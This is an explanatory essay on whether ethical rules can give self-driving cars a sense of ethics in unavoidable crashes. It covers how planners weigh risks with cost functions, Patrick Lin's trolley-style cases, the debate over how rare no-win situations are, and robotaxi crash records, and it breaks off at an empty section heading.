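# Whether Ethical Rules Can Give Self-Driving Cars a Sense of Ethics in No-Win Situations

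## How an automated car chooses what to do

An automated vehicle, or self-driving car, has software that does all the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Several companies now run such cars as taxis with nobody at the wheel. The ethics of these cars became a distinct subject in the mid-2010s, when the philosopher Patrick Lin argued that they will face unavoidable crashes and so need a "sense of ethics", an ability to notice what matters morally in a situation and act on it, including in cases nobody foresaw. Whether anyone could write that ability as rules, or train it into a machine, depends partly on moral philosophy and partly on how the driving software works.

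### One decision, step by step

Suppose an automated car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow two-lane road. Its software uses sensor data to identify the cyclist 20 metres ahead, a parked van beyond, and perhaps a car approaching in the other lane. Waymo (2024), the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, lists its sensors as cameras, radar, external microphones and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects.

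The software then predicts how the cyclist and the oncoming car will move. The cyclist will probably keep straight on but may swing out to get round the van, so the software assigns a probability to each possibility. It does the same for the car.

The planner, the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds, uses those predictions. In the classical design, it generates many candidate paths and discards any that break a hard constraint, a condition every path must meet. It then scores the drawbacks of each remaining path with a formula called a cost function and chooses the path with the lowest score.

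The car then follows only the first fraction of a second of that path before new sensor data arrives and the cycle begins again. Tesla's cars issue control commands 36 times a second, according to the outline of an October 2025 talk by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels less than 40 centimetres between commands. The software therefore makes a few dozen decisions in a row during a swerve that a witness would call one decision.

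### Why a weight is already a value judgement

Suppose the planner in the car behind the cyclist has three candidate paths. Its cost function takes the chance of injuring the cyclist, the chance of injuring the car's passengers, and the delay, multiplies each by a weight the designers chose, and adds up the results. The figures below are invented, with chances in millionths and delay in seconds. The last three columns give each path's total cost under three sets of weights, each listed in the order cyclist, passengers, delay.

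| Path | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passengers | Delay | Weights 1, 1, 0.1 | Weights 1, 1, 0.3 | Weights 1, 2, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 20 | **2** | 6 | 6 |
| Pass close, within the lane | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | **4** |
| Pass wide, over the centre line | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | **3** | 5 |

With the first set of weights, the car waits. If the designers raise the weight on delay from 0.1 to 0.3, it passes wide. If they also double the weight on the passengers, it squeezes past the cyclist. Only the weights differ between the three columns; the road and the probabilities are the same. A delay weight of 0.1 means that ten seconds of waiting counts the same as a one-in-a-million chance of injuring the cyclist. At 0.3, a little over three seconds counts the same as that chance. A passenger weight of 2 means that the designers count a risk to a passenger as twice as bad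 as the same risk to the cyclist.

Leaving a harm out of the formula can also change what the car does. A head-on crash would also injure the people in the oncoming car, but none of the three columns counts them, which is the same as giving them a weight of zero. Under the middle set of weights, adding them at a weight of 1 would raise the wide pass from 3 to 5, and the car would take the close pass instead. The designers could have left them out simply by forgetting a term, without having any view about oncoming drivers.

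A hard constraint rules out a path before the scoring starts. If the designers require a gap of at least 1.5 metres from any cyclist, and the close pass leaves less, the planner rejects that path however much time it would save. In effect, the constraint has an infinite weight. Hard constraints give firm protection as long as some path satisfies all of them. If the cyclist falls just as a lorry fills the other lane, there may be no such path, and the planner needs an instruction about which constraint to give up first. This instruction matters most in a no-win case, a driving situation in which every available action does serious harm or breaks a serious duty.

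### Software that learns to drive

Engineers used to write most of this software by hand, module by module. The newer approach uses a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers instead of written instructions. Engineers feed the network recordings of driving, compare the path it produces with the path the driver took, and adjust the numbers to reduce the difference. The training is called "end-to-end" when those adjustments run from the driving output back to the sensor input.

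Tesla's engineers say they made this switch because, in the modular system, "codifying human values is really difficult" (Elluswamy, 2025, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*). Elluswamy gave the example of a large puddle on a two-way road, which a car can drive through or go round on the wrong side. A cost function would need figures for the unpleasantness of the puddle and the risk of the oncoming lane, and the right figures depend on how far the driver can see and whether anything is coming. A person looking at the scene decides at once. Braking poses the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since the right moment to start varies with speed and situation, and people differ in what they find comfortable.

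The network that replaced the modules takes in camera video and other data and outputs the next action. Elluswamy (2026) said in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that the input for 30 seconds of driving is roughly two billion tokens, or units of data, and the output is two tokens, the next steering command and the next acceleration. The same talk included a video of a Tesla that began to brake when the car ahead started to spin away from its lane, before that car hit the barrier and could bounce back. A programmer would have had trouble anticipating that case, and Elluswamy credits the behaviour to the volume of training data.

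A network trained on recordings of human drivers still contains value judgements, but they are harder to find. It learns some trade-off between delay and risk from those drivers, and no engineer can look it up in a table of weights. Somebody also has to select the recordings. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans", but leaves open who decides what counts as high quality. The document concerns the system that Tesla sells to private owners, who must watch the road. In it, Tesla asks for permission to let the car exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to keep pace with surrounding traffic. A network trained on human drivers will tend to do this because they do, whereas a planner with the speed limit as a hard constraint could not.

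Waymo also relies on learned software but adds a check. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one network quickly fuses sensor data into objects and their positions. A second, a vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together), interprets unusual scenes more slowly. For example, if a vehicle is on fire in an otherwise clear road, the model can prompt the car to turn round. A third component uses both results to predict what other road users will do and generate paths. A separate onboard layer then checks each path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer a "hard backstop" and rejects pure end-to-end designs because engineers cannot easily see how they reach a decision. Waymo describes the backstop as AI-based, so it is not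 a simple list of rules.

Waymo's engineers also train the driving network in simulation, where it receives rewards and penalties. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so the weights have to be chosen here too. Another Waymo program grades the driving on safety, obedience to traffic law, smoothness in turns and comfort in braking, and people at Waymo must decide how much each counts.

The companies' systems differ less than they may seem to. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo, too, trains its network end-to-end. It also notes that the British company Wayve advertises a single network for the whole driving task but shows a "safety expert sub-system" in its diagram. By their own accounts, Waymo, Tesla and Wayve all use more than a hand-written cost function to choose a path. Anyone who proposes to give a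 car ethical rules therefore has to say whether the rules would go into the constraints of a checking layer, the rewards used in training, or the choice of recordings.

The need to decide quickly limits the options further. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control. If a car could reason about right and wrong in words, it would probably use such a model, which would be of little help in the last half-second before an impact.

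### The trolley problem and three kinds of moral theory

Elluswamy wrote that self-driving cars are "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems", according to Teslarati, a news site about Tesla. The phrase goes back to a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one, and whoever is on the chosen track will die. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one. Foot compared this with a judge who could save five hostages from a mob by having an innocent man executed for a crime, which most people think the judge must not do. Both cases trade one life for five, so the numbers cannot explain the difference. Foot argued that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. The tram driver will kill someone either way and should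 kill as few as possible, while the judge has to choose between killing one person and failing to save five.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the trolley problem in 1976, later challenged this answer by giving the choice to a bystander next to a switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody and only lets five people die, so on Foot's account the bystander should leave the switch alone. Yet most people think it is permissible to throw the switch, and most of the same people would refuse to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Philosophers still disagree about what separates the two cases, and Thomson eventually concluded that the bystander may not throw the switch after all. It is also unclear whether an automated car is more like the driver or the bystander. Its software is driving, as Foot's tram driver was, but the engineers who shaped its behaviour did so long before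 the crash and knew nobody involved.

People's answers to such cases draw on three families of moral theory. *Consequentialism* is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome; utilitarianism, which counts everyone's welfare equally, is its best-known form. In a crash, a consequentialist would consider how many people each path is likely to hurt and how badly, then choose the path with the least expected harm.

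*Deontology* is the view that duties and rights limit what a person may do, even to bring about a better outcome. Many deontologists hold that killing is worse than letting die, and Foot's answer relies on this distinction. In a crash, a deontologist would ask whether swerving would redirect the danger to someone it did not already threaten, and whether it would violate anyone's rights.

Under T. M. Scanlon's version of *contractualism*, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. To judge a car's choice in a crash, a contractualist would ask whether each person at risk, passenger or pedestrian, could accept the principle behind it, and would compare their objections one by one instead of adding up the harms.

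These theories resemble parts of a planner, and researchers have built experimental planners on that resemblance. A cost function adds up harms much as a consequentialist does, and a hard constraint forbids an action much as a deontologist might. The resemblance is only in form, since a cost function that counts harm to passengers double still adds up harms, but with weights no utilitarian would accept.

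### Where driverless services run

Waymo had opened its service in 14 US cities by early September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By mid-November the figure was 15, with more than 500,000 paid trips a week (网易科技, 2026, *自动驾驶，还没有赢家*, a Chinese survey of the industry). Tesla's service is smaller. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists cars without a safety driver in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, and cars with one in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's cars averaged 3.90 million miles a week with no human driver in the second quarter, while Tesla's best week up to late October was 558,000 (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

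The Chinese company Baidu runs fully driverless cars in Shenzhen and Dubai under the name Apollo Go. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) put its reach at 30 cities by October, including some where it is only testing. Europe is at an earlier stage. Uber and Wayve began carrying passengers in London in September with a driver aboard ready to intervene (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). Waymo had planned to start commercial service in London the same month, but the authorities had not issued a permit by 15 September (Popa, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, 2026).

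## The argument that a car needs a sense of ethics

Lin developed his argument when automated cars were still prototypes with engineers on board. Lin, in *Ethics and Autonomous Cars*, the summary of a talk from that period, wrote that crashes involving such cars are inevitable. He added that any design under which a car strikes one object instead of another needs a judgement about how much each object matters. The whole argument has five steps:

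1. Some crashes are unavoidable, even for a car whose sensors and software work perfectly.
2. In some of those crashes the car can still affect whom it hits, so choosing a path means weighing one person's safety against another's.
3. No measurement or engineering test can discover the right weights. People have to choose them.
4. Obeying traffic law, braking hard or handing control to a human does not settle what the car should do.
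5. The car therefore needs ethics.

The conclusion could mean only that the people who build the car must make ethical choices and be ready to defend them, or that the car itself needs a sense of ethics. Lin's wording suggests the second, more ambitious reading, and he adds that a sense of ethics is notoriously hard to turn into algorithms.

### Lin's cases

Lin opens with a car that can swerve left and kill an eight-year-old girl, swerve right and kill an 80-year-old woman, or go straight and kill both. Many people would spare the girl because she has more of her life ahead of her. But the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, commits its members to treat people fairly regardless of age, and Lin thinks an engineer who programmed the car to spare the younger person would break that commitment. Going straight treats the two equally but kills one more person. For anyone who would accept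 that, Lin offers a variant in which going straight would kill 10 or 100 pedestrians and swerving would kill only one. He is also uneasy about choosing at random. The car in this example already has information on both ages and every outcome, so more data would not settle the choice.

Lin uses the term "crash optimisation" for choosing which collision to have when one is unavoidable. The obvious aim is to do the least harm, and Lin tests it with a case in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm will hit that rider. This penalises people for being careful, and some riders who learned of it might stop wearing helmets. A designer could instead program the car to hit the rider without a helmet, on the ground that this rider was reckless, but the designer would then be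 judging what people deserve as well as how much harm the crash would do.

The same problem arises with cars. A car programmed to protect its own passengers first should hit the lightest thing available, such as a Mini Cooper, while one programmed to protect other people first should hit a sturdy Volvo, whose occupants will probably be all right. Either way, the owners of one kind of vehicle face an extra risk through no fault of their own. Lin compares such software to a targeting algorithm. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, also uses the helmet case and suggests that designers may have to keep some facts, such as who is wearing a helmet, out of the car's calculations.

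In another case, a car is driving on a narrow road beside a cliff when a school bus with 28 children comes round the bend, partly in the car's lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, or drive off the cliff and kill its only occupant. If each of the 30 people in the two vehicles, including the bus driver, has a one-in-three chance of dying in a collision, the expected number of deaths is 10, against one for the cliff. A consequentialist would therefore send the car over the edge, as they would whenever the average chance of death in a collision is above one in 30.

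Lin contrasts this with hitting a car carrying five people, which would involve six people in all. He says a consequentialist would stay on the road in this case, since the expected number of deaths is only 0.6. But that figure assumes odds of one in ten, while he used one in three for the bus. At one in three, the expected number of deaths would be two, and the car would still go off the cliff.

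| Chance of death for each person in a collision | Expected deaths, bus (30 people) | Expected deaths, car with five (6 people) | Deaths, cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 in 40 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1 |

The contrast Lin wants appears only in the middle row. The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same odds of dying, but the bus passengers would probably fare much better because a bus is so much heavier than a car. If the person in the car had an even chance of dying and each of the 29 people on the bus had one chance in a hundred, the expected deaths would be 0.5 + 0.29 = 0.79. Under the same formula, the car would then stay on the road. A planner that decides by expected deaths therefore needs good estimates of injury risk as well as a moral theory.

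Lin's main worry about the bus example is consent. A driver who chose to go off the cliff might be acting nobly, but it would be very different for a car to make that choice for a passenger who had no idea it could, even if doing so saved more lives.

Ordinary crash avoidance can also go wrong. In one of Lin's examples, an automated car is waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it, and a pickup truck is about to hit it from behind. If the car stayed put, its passenger would probably suffer whiplash at worst. But the car is sensibly programmed to avoid a crash when it safely can, so it turns right, and the truck hits the children. Lin thinks the car, or its passenger, killed them, much as someone would who pulled away a shield that another person was holding against gunfire. He also describes a car that takes control from an inattentive driver who is about to hit five pedestrians,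 then swerves and kills one. The driver would have killed all five if the system had done nothing, but the manufacturer is responsible for the one death because the system acted.

Lin's most ordinary example is a deer. He cites an estimate that deer cause more than a million car accidents a year in the United States. The car has to decide how hard to brake, which depends on the road surface and on whether a lorry is close behind. It may be safer to run over a squirrel than to swerve, but a deer can wreck the car. Swerving could put the car in a ditch on the right or in the path of an oncoming family on the left. Drivers face some version of this every day, and any software that handles it has a choice built in for each of these cases.

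### Why Lin judges the programmer more strictly

A driver who is startled by an animal and swerves into oncoming traffic may kill a family and still not face prosecution, because the driver had no time to think and did not intend to hurt anyone. A programmer who gives a car the same manoeuvre makes that decision in advance, perhaps a year earlier. *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, Lin's essay in the *Atlantic*, argues that designers "have the time to get it right" and so bear more responsibility when things go badly. Lin thinks a prosecutor could call it premeditated homicide if the programmer of the car at the junction foresaw that it would expose the children, or gross negligence if the programmer did not.

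There is a third possibility. Engineers install airbags knowing that one will occasionally kill someone who would otherwise have lived, because airbags save far more people than they kill. The engineers foresee some deaths but don't choose the victims. A programmer who makes cars dodge rear-end crashes can be in the same position, provided someone has checked whom the maneuver might endanger. Lin's comparison with the panicking driver is a good argument for a duty to check, but a weaker one for treating every resulting death as something like a killing.

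In 2016 the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids also stressed that the bystander in the trolley problem decides alone and at once, whereas many people develop crash software, planning for whole classes of events and able to consult the public, lawyers and each other. Nyholm and Smids took this as a reason not to treat crash software as a trolley problem, but it also supports Lin's view that the software's designers have fewer excuses.

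Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that people hold machines to a standard they would never apply to drivers, and that this leads to more deaths by delaying safer cars. About 115 people die on American roads on an average day. Slotkin is asking how safe a car must be before it may drive at all, whereas Lin is concerned with who is accountable for the choices built into it. A government could allow a car on the road because it crashes less than people do, and still require its makers to explain how it chooses in the crashes that remain.

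### Whether a careful car always has a way out

Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama defined an *inevitable collision state* as a state from which a robot will eventually hit something whatever path it follows. Let *s* be the car's present position, speed and heading, and let *u* be any sequence of steering, braking and acceleration it can carry out. Then *s* is an inevitable collision state if, for every *u*, there is some later time at which the car and an obstacle occupy the same space.

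A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour that brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 8 metres per second every second, needs about 12 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead with parked cars on one side and a lorry on the other, the car is in an inevitable collision state and will hit something. If it brakes in a straight line, it will hit the pedestrian at about 21 kilometres an hour. If the lane beside it were empty, the car might still get past the pedestrian, in which case it would not be in an inevitable collision state.

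*A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) describes computing and avoiding states in which a collision is unavoidable as an accepted definition of safety among people who write planners. Researchers can also find these states in recordings of real traffic. The method in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) takes the paths that the surrounding vehicles followed and searches for any sequence of accelerations, within the limits of tyre grip, that would have kept the car clear of them. If the search finds none, the collision was already unavoidable. This is harder to determine on the road, because the car has to predict where everyone else will go.

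Some people in the industry think that a well-designed automated car could not, in theory, reach a situation in which it was unable to prevent an accident. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), one of them is David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo and calls the trolley problem for cars a myth.

Automated cars cannot avoid every crash. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gives the example of an automated car waiting at a red light, with vehicles on every side, as a distracted lorry driver approaches from behind. Even perfect sensors would not help the car. Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, but only 82% when it replaced the other driver.

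Careful driving can make such states rarer, but it makes trips slower. To stop within two metres of a child who steps out from behind a van, the car in the example above would have to pass every parked van at no more than about 20 kilometres an hour. Few passengers would accept that on every street. The number of unavoidable crashes therefore depends partly on how much delay the designers are willing to impose, and deciding that is the same kind of judgement as choosing the weights in a cost function.

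### From an unavoidable crash to a choice of victim

Goodall's boxed-in car cannot avoid being hit, but it does not have to choose between people. Lin's no-win cases require a car that cannot stop, still has enough control to determine whom it hits, and can roughly predict the outcome of each path. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objected in 2018 that these assumptions are in tension, since a car with that much control could usually avoid the crash. In Justice Everywhere's interview *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, he called it a mistake to approach unavoidable crashes as trolley problems.

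Braking and steering share a tyre's limited grip, so a car that brakes as hard as it can has none left for steering. But a car that uses half of its grip to steer still has about 87% of it for braking. In the example with the pedestrian 10 metres ahead, such a car could in principle shift about 1.8 metres sideways, roughly its own width, before it reached the pedestrian. Its forward speed by then would be about 27 kilometres an hour, compared with 21 under full braking. A real car would move less far sideways, since steering takes time to act. A car that cannot stop in time may therefore still have some choice of what to hit, but steering makes the impact faster.

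Predicting where each path would lead is harder. Julian De Freitas and colleagues argued in 2020 that "driverless dilemmas" are very rare, that a car could not reliably tell when it was in one, and that it would seldom have enough control to carry out its choice. In 2021 De Freitas, Bryant Walker Smith and others proposed replacing the dilemmas with practical tests of a car's common sense on the road. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects that a trolley case offers a single decision with known results, which is not how a planner works. The car may have made the decisions that mattered most several seconds before a crash became certain.

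Engineers have nevertheless worked on reducing the harm from crashes. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites planners designed to minimise injury risk or collision severity once a crash looks likely, which is crash optimisation in Lin's sense. These planners would have no purpose if a careful car could always avoid a crash. They can also work with uncertain outcomes, for example by comparing a 60% chance of a bad injury with a 20% chance of a worse one. A car may well face unequal risks to different people, even though De Freitas and colleagues are right that it will never face a clean choice between two certain deaths.

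A separate dispute concerns what the thought experiments are for. Lin compares them to sending spiders into space, where no spider lives, to isolate the effect of weightlessness on their webs. Geoff Keeling defended trolley cases along similar lines in 2020, arguing that a case that will never happen can still show which considerations matter morally, and that those considerations also apply in the messier crashes that do happen. The helmet case, for example, exposes a flaw in the rule "always minimise harm" whether or not any car ever meets those two riders. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that the questions of how to program cars for accidents and whether trolley cases help have dominated the debate about the ethics of these vehicles.

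Keeling's defence succeeds for trolley cases as tests of principles, but it leaves open how often cars will meet anything like them. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* starts from an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley case came up only once in 12 billion miles, there would still be about 1,000 a year. The rate is hypothetical, but the calculation shows that an event too rare for any driver to expect can still happen somewhere nearly three times a day.

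### What the crash records can show

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller gap over roughly 50 million miles, with Waymo's cars having 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

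The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had about 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. Those include crashes in which someone drives into the back of a Waymo, which the car can do little to prevent. The case of the boxed-in car at the red light therefore resembles the type of crash that automation has reduced least.

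These records have limits that bear on Lin's argument. Analysts have noted that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the figures don't cover anything like a cliff road. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report fatal crashes separately. Goodall's 2014 paper cites a calculation that an automated car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 99% confidence, that it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

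There is even less evidence about no-win cases. A reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, in the most serious category leaves Waymo with about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Choices like the ones Lin describes are most likely to be found in those three crashes, or in near misses where the car faced such a choice and everyone was lucky. Waymo publishes counts by crash type and severity, but to recognise a no-win case, an investigator would also need the paths the planner considered and the harm it predicted for each.

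There appears to be no documented crash from 2025 or 2026 in which an automated car had a real choice of whom to endanger. That is to be expected even if such cases do occur, as long as they are rare. If they occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of encountering none in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*). If the rate were one case per 12 billion miles, Waymo's fleet would have had about a 98% chance of encountering none in its first 271.3 million miles. At its recent pace of 3.9 million miles a week, it would encounter one about every 59 years on average.

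The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of no-win cases. The chance of meeting none falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, which for Waymo's mileage means one case in 90 million miles. If its cars have met none, no-win cases are probably rarer than that on the streets where they drive. But a rate just under this limit would still produce about 130,000 cases a year over the world's 12 trillion miles. The record is good evidence that automation reduces crashes, and so presumably the occasions for hard choices, but it is consistent with there being either no such choices or many thousands of them.

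### Whether braking or the law settles the matter

Lin argues that a car company can't avoid the subject by programming its cars to stay in the lane, obey the law and brake as hard as possible, because braking is sometimes dangerous, for example on a wet road or with another vehicle close behind. Goodall adds that at highway speeds, braking and swerving together often works better than braking alone. Handing control to a person doesn't solve the problem either. Lin cites simulator experiments in which drivers who had been reading or napping needed up to 40 seconds to understand the situation again, while drivers in a typical accident have only one or two seconds to react. A robotaxi has no driver to take over.

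The law has a similar limit. Lin argues in an *Atlantic* essay that good judgement sometimes requires breaking a rule, and that a car cannot learn from the rule itself when to break it. Lin's example is a branch that sticks out over a highway with no oncoming traffic. A person would drift across the double yellow line to go round it, but a car that may never cross that line might stop dead, and the driver behind might run into it.

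Braking in the lane has some advantages. Other road users can predict it, it works even when the car has misjudged what is ahead, and it does not move the danger to someone who was safe. Many deontologists would give that last reason great weight. Braking also produces an answer in every one of Lin's cases, including the girl and the grandmother, where it kills both. But a company that adopts it has still decided that predictability and not redirecting harm are worth the extra deaths in cases like that one. The fourth step therefore holds in the sense that matters to Lin, because somebody still has to justify the default.

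### Where the weights could come from

Engineers might reply that society already has numbers for weighing deaths against delay. Goodall's 2016 paper reports that the US Department of Transportation recommended spending up to $9.4 million to prevent one death and valued an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30. At those values, preventing one death is worth about 81 years of travellers' time, and avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth about 42 minutes. A designer could put those figures straight into a cost function.

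Officials use a dollar value for a life, such as $9.4 million, to decide which safety projects to pay for when nobody knows whom a project will save. Goodall warns against applying it where death is nearly certain, since nobody consults it before deciding whether to rescue trapped miners, and paying $9.4 million does not entitle anyone to kill. He suggests that the weight on a life might rise steeply as death becomes more likely. Crash data cannot determine how steeply, so the weights would still be a choice.

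A patent Google obtained in 2015 gives an example of such weights. A car has stopped behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light, and the planner evaluates a move into the left lane to see better. It multiplies the severity of each possible bad event by its probability. The figures are illustrative, and Google may never have used them in a car.

| Bad event | Size | Probability | Penalty |
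|---|---|---|---|
| Truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Vehicle from behind hits the car | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Car hits a pedestrian | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Car loses its present camera view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Car loses other sensor information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| Move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The penalties for the four collisions add up to 6.5 points. The penalty for spoiling a planned turn is 50, nearly eight times as much. Hitting a pedestrian counts as five times as bad as hitting an oncoming vehicle. There may be good reasons for these penalties, but they are not facts about roads or sensors.

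Learning from experience does not remove the difficulty, because somebody has to set the rewards. Roff points out that the mathematics cannot help anyone who does not already know the right answer. Roff uses this to argue against trolley cases, but it also supports Lin's third step.

### Risk in ordinary driving

Goodall thinks the debate should focus on routine driving. People seldom remember making an ethical decision at the wheel because they think of ethics as a matter of life and death. Yet a driver who swerves slightly to avoid a jaywalker accepts a small risk for a stranger's sake. An automated car constantly makes similar choices, such as where to position itself in its lane, how much room to leave a pedestrian and how closely to follow the car ahead. Each choice shifts a little risk from one person to another.

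One of Goodall's examples is another Google patent, in which an automated car drives in the middle lane of a freeway between a large truck and a small car. Hitting the small car would do less damage overall, so the automated car moves away from the truck and towards the small car. This hardly matters on any one trip, but over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without any of them having agreed to it. Following distance could have a similar effect. If automated cars keep further back from vehicles that do a lot of damage in a crash, which tend to be the heavy ones, they will hit small, cheap cars more often. People on low incomes may own more of those, so a designer who wanted only to improve safety could put them at greater risk without thinking about income.

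Such effects are small per mile but add up over many miles. Suppose that a habit of lane position causes one extra injury crash in every 100 million miles. At its recent pace, Waymo's fleet would cause about two a year, too few to detect in the statistics. If every car in the world drove that way, there would be 120,000 a year, over a hundred times the number of trolley cases in the calculation above. Himmelreich makes the same case for pedestrian crossings and the design of traffic as a whole, and calls extreme situations "a distraction". When one company's software drives thousands of cars, a decision about how to approach a crossing can affect a whole city.

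Everyday driving choices also involve values other than safety. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) study a car stuck behind a cyclist. They note that automated cars tend to stick to the rules in such cases, while human drivers bend them. Their software scores each manoeuvre from 0 to 1 for how well it respects the reasons of a policymaker, the cyclist and the driver. If a score falls below a threshold, which someone has to set, the car must plan again. In simulation, this helped the car respond to the reasons of all three.

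The planner works with probabilities here, so it can choose a path without certainty about the outcome. Goodall imagines a car that estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road if she is there, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. Multiplying the first two gives a 63% chance that a pedestrian will run out, compared with a 2% chance that a vehicle is beside the car. If each would lead to a collision, changing lanes is the better choice unless hitting the vehicle would be more than about 31 times as bad as hitting the pedestrian, which is a moral judgement.

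This version of the argument does not depend on how often no-win cases occur. If a car distributes risk on every trip, its designers face Lin's question about weights even if no car ever has to choose between hitting a girl and hitting a grandmother. Goodall still uses the extreme cases to check any proposed policy, since a planner that behaves sensibly in ordinary traffic might do something indefensible when a death is nearly certain.

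Everyday risk supports the modest reading of Lin's conclusion, that designers must make ethical choices and defend them. They can choose a lane position or a following distance in advance, with data and public debate, and the car only has to carry out the choice. An ethical ability in the car itself would matter most in situations the designers did not foresee. Slotkin describes one from December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and traffic lights failed across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dead lights as four-way stops, as programmed, and sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars stood still with their hazard lights on while human drivers went round them. By Waymo's account, its cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions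 that day without crashes or injuries.

Waymo can write a better procedure for the next blackout. The ambitious reading of Lin's conclusion depends on surprises in which no procedure exists, stopping is unsafe, and the choice puts someone in serious danger. The blackout met at most the first of these conditions.

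## What it means for a case to have no correct answer

Lin thinks some no-win cases have no correct answer, a phrase that can mean at least five things. All the options may be bad, but one less bad than the rest. There may be a right option that nobody can identify. Two options may be equally bad. Two options may be so different in kind that they cannot be ranked against each other. Or the person choosing may do wrong whatever they choose. A designer needs to know which of these applies because the remedies differ. For example, better sensors can help when a blurred camera image hides the right option, but they cannot break a tie between equally bad options, as a coin toss can.

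### Hard cases that do have an answer

Suppose a robotaxi's brakes fail on a hill. It can hit people queuing at a bus stop or scrape to a halt along a stone wall, which will bruise its passenger. Both outcomes are bad, but the car should obviously choose the wall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a similar but grimmer case, in which an army medic must amputate a soldier's leg to save his life but has too little anaesthetic. The medic will deeply regret causing the pain but has done nothing wrong. When one option is clearly less bad, as in these cases, a car's designer needs only a sound ranking of harms.

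Suppose there is an object in the lane at dusk, and the car can either hit it or swerve into a ditch. The car should hit the object if it is an empty box and swerve if it is a crouching child. There is a right answer, but the car cannot determine it. Designers can respond with better sensors, or by making the car slow down whenever it cannot identify an object. Designers may also know all the facts and still be unsure how much a passenger's safety should count against a pedestrian's. They might resolve that uncertainty by thinking more about it, but not by collecting more data.

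Philosophers call a conflict between duties "epistemic" if one duty takes priority but the person cannot tell which, and "ontological" if neither does. The two can feel the same to the person choosing. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who was torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French forces. Some philosophers think the student would have known what to do if he had known how much difference he would make to the war. Others think his two duties were equally strong. His puzzlement is consistent with both readings, as is engineers' puzzlement over what a self-driving car should do in a no-win crash.

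### Telling a tie from a failed comparison

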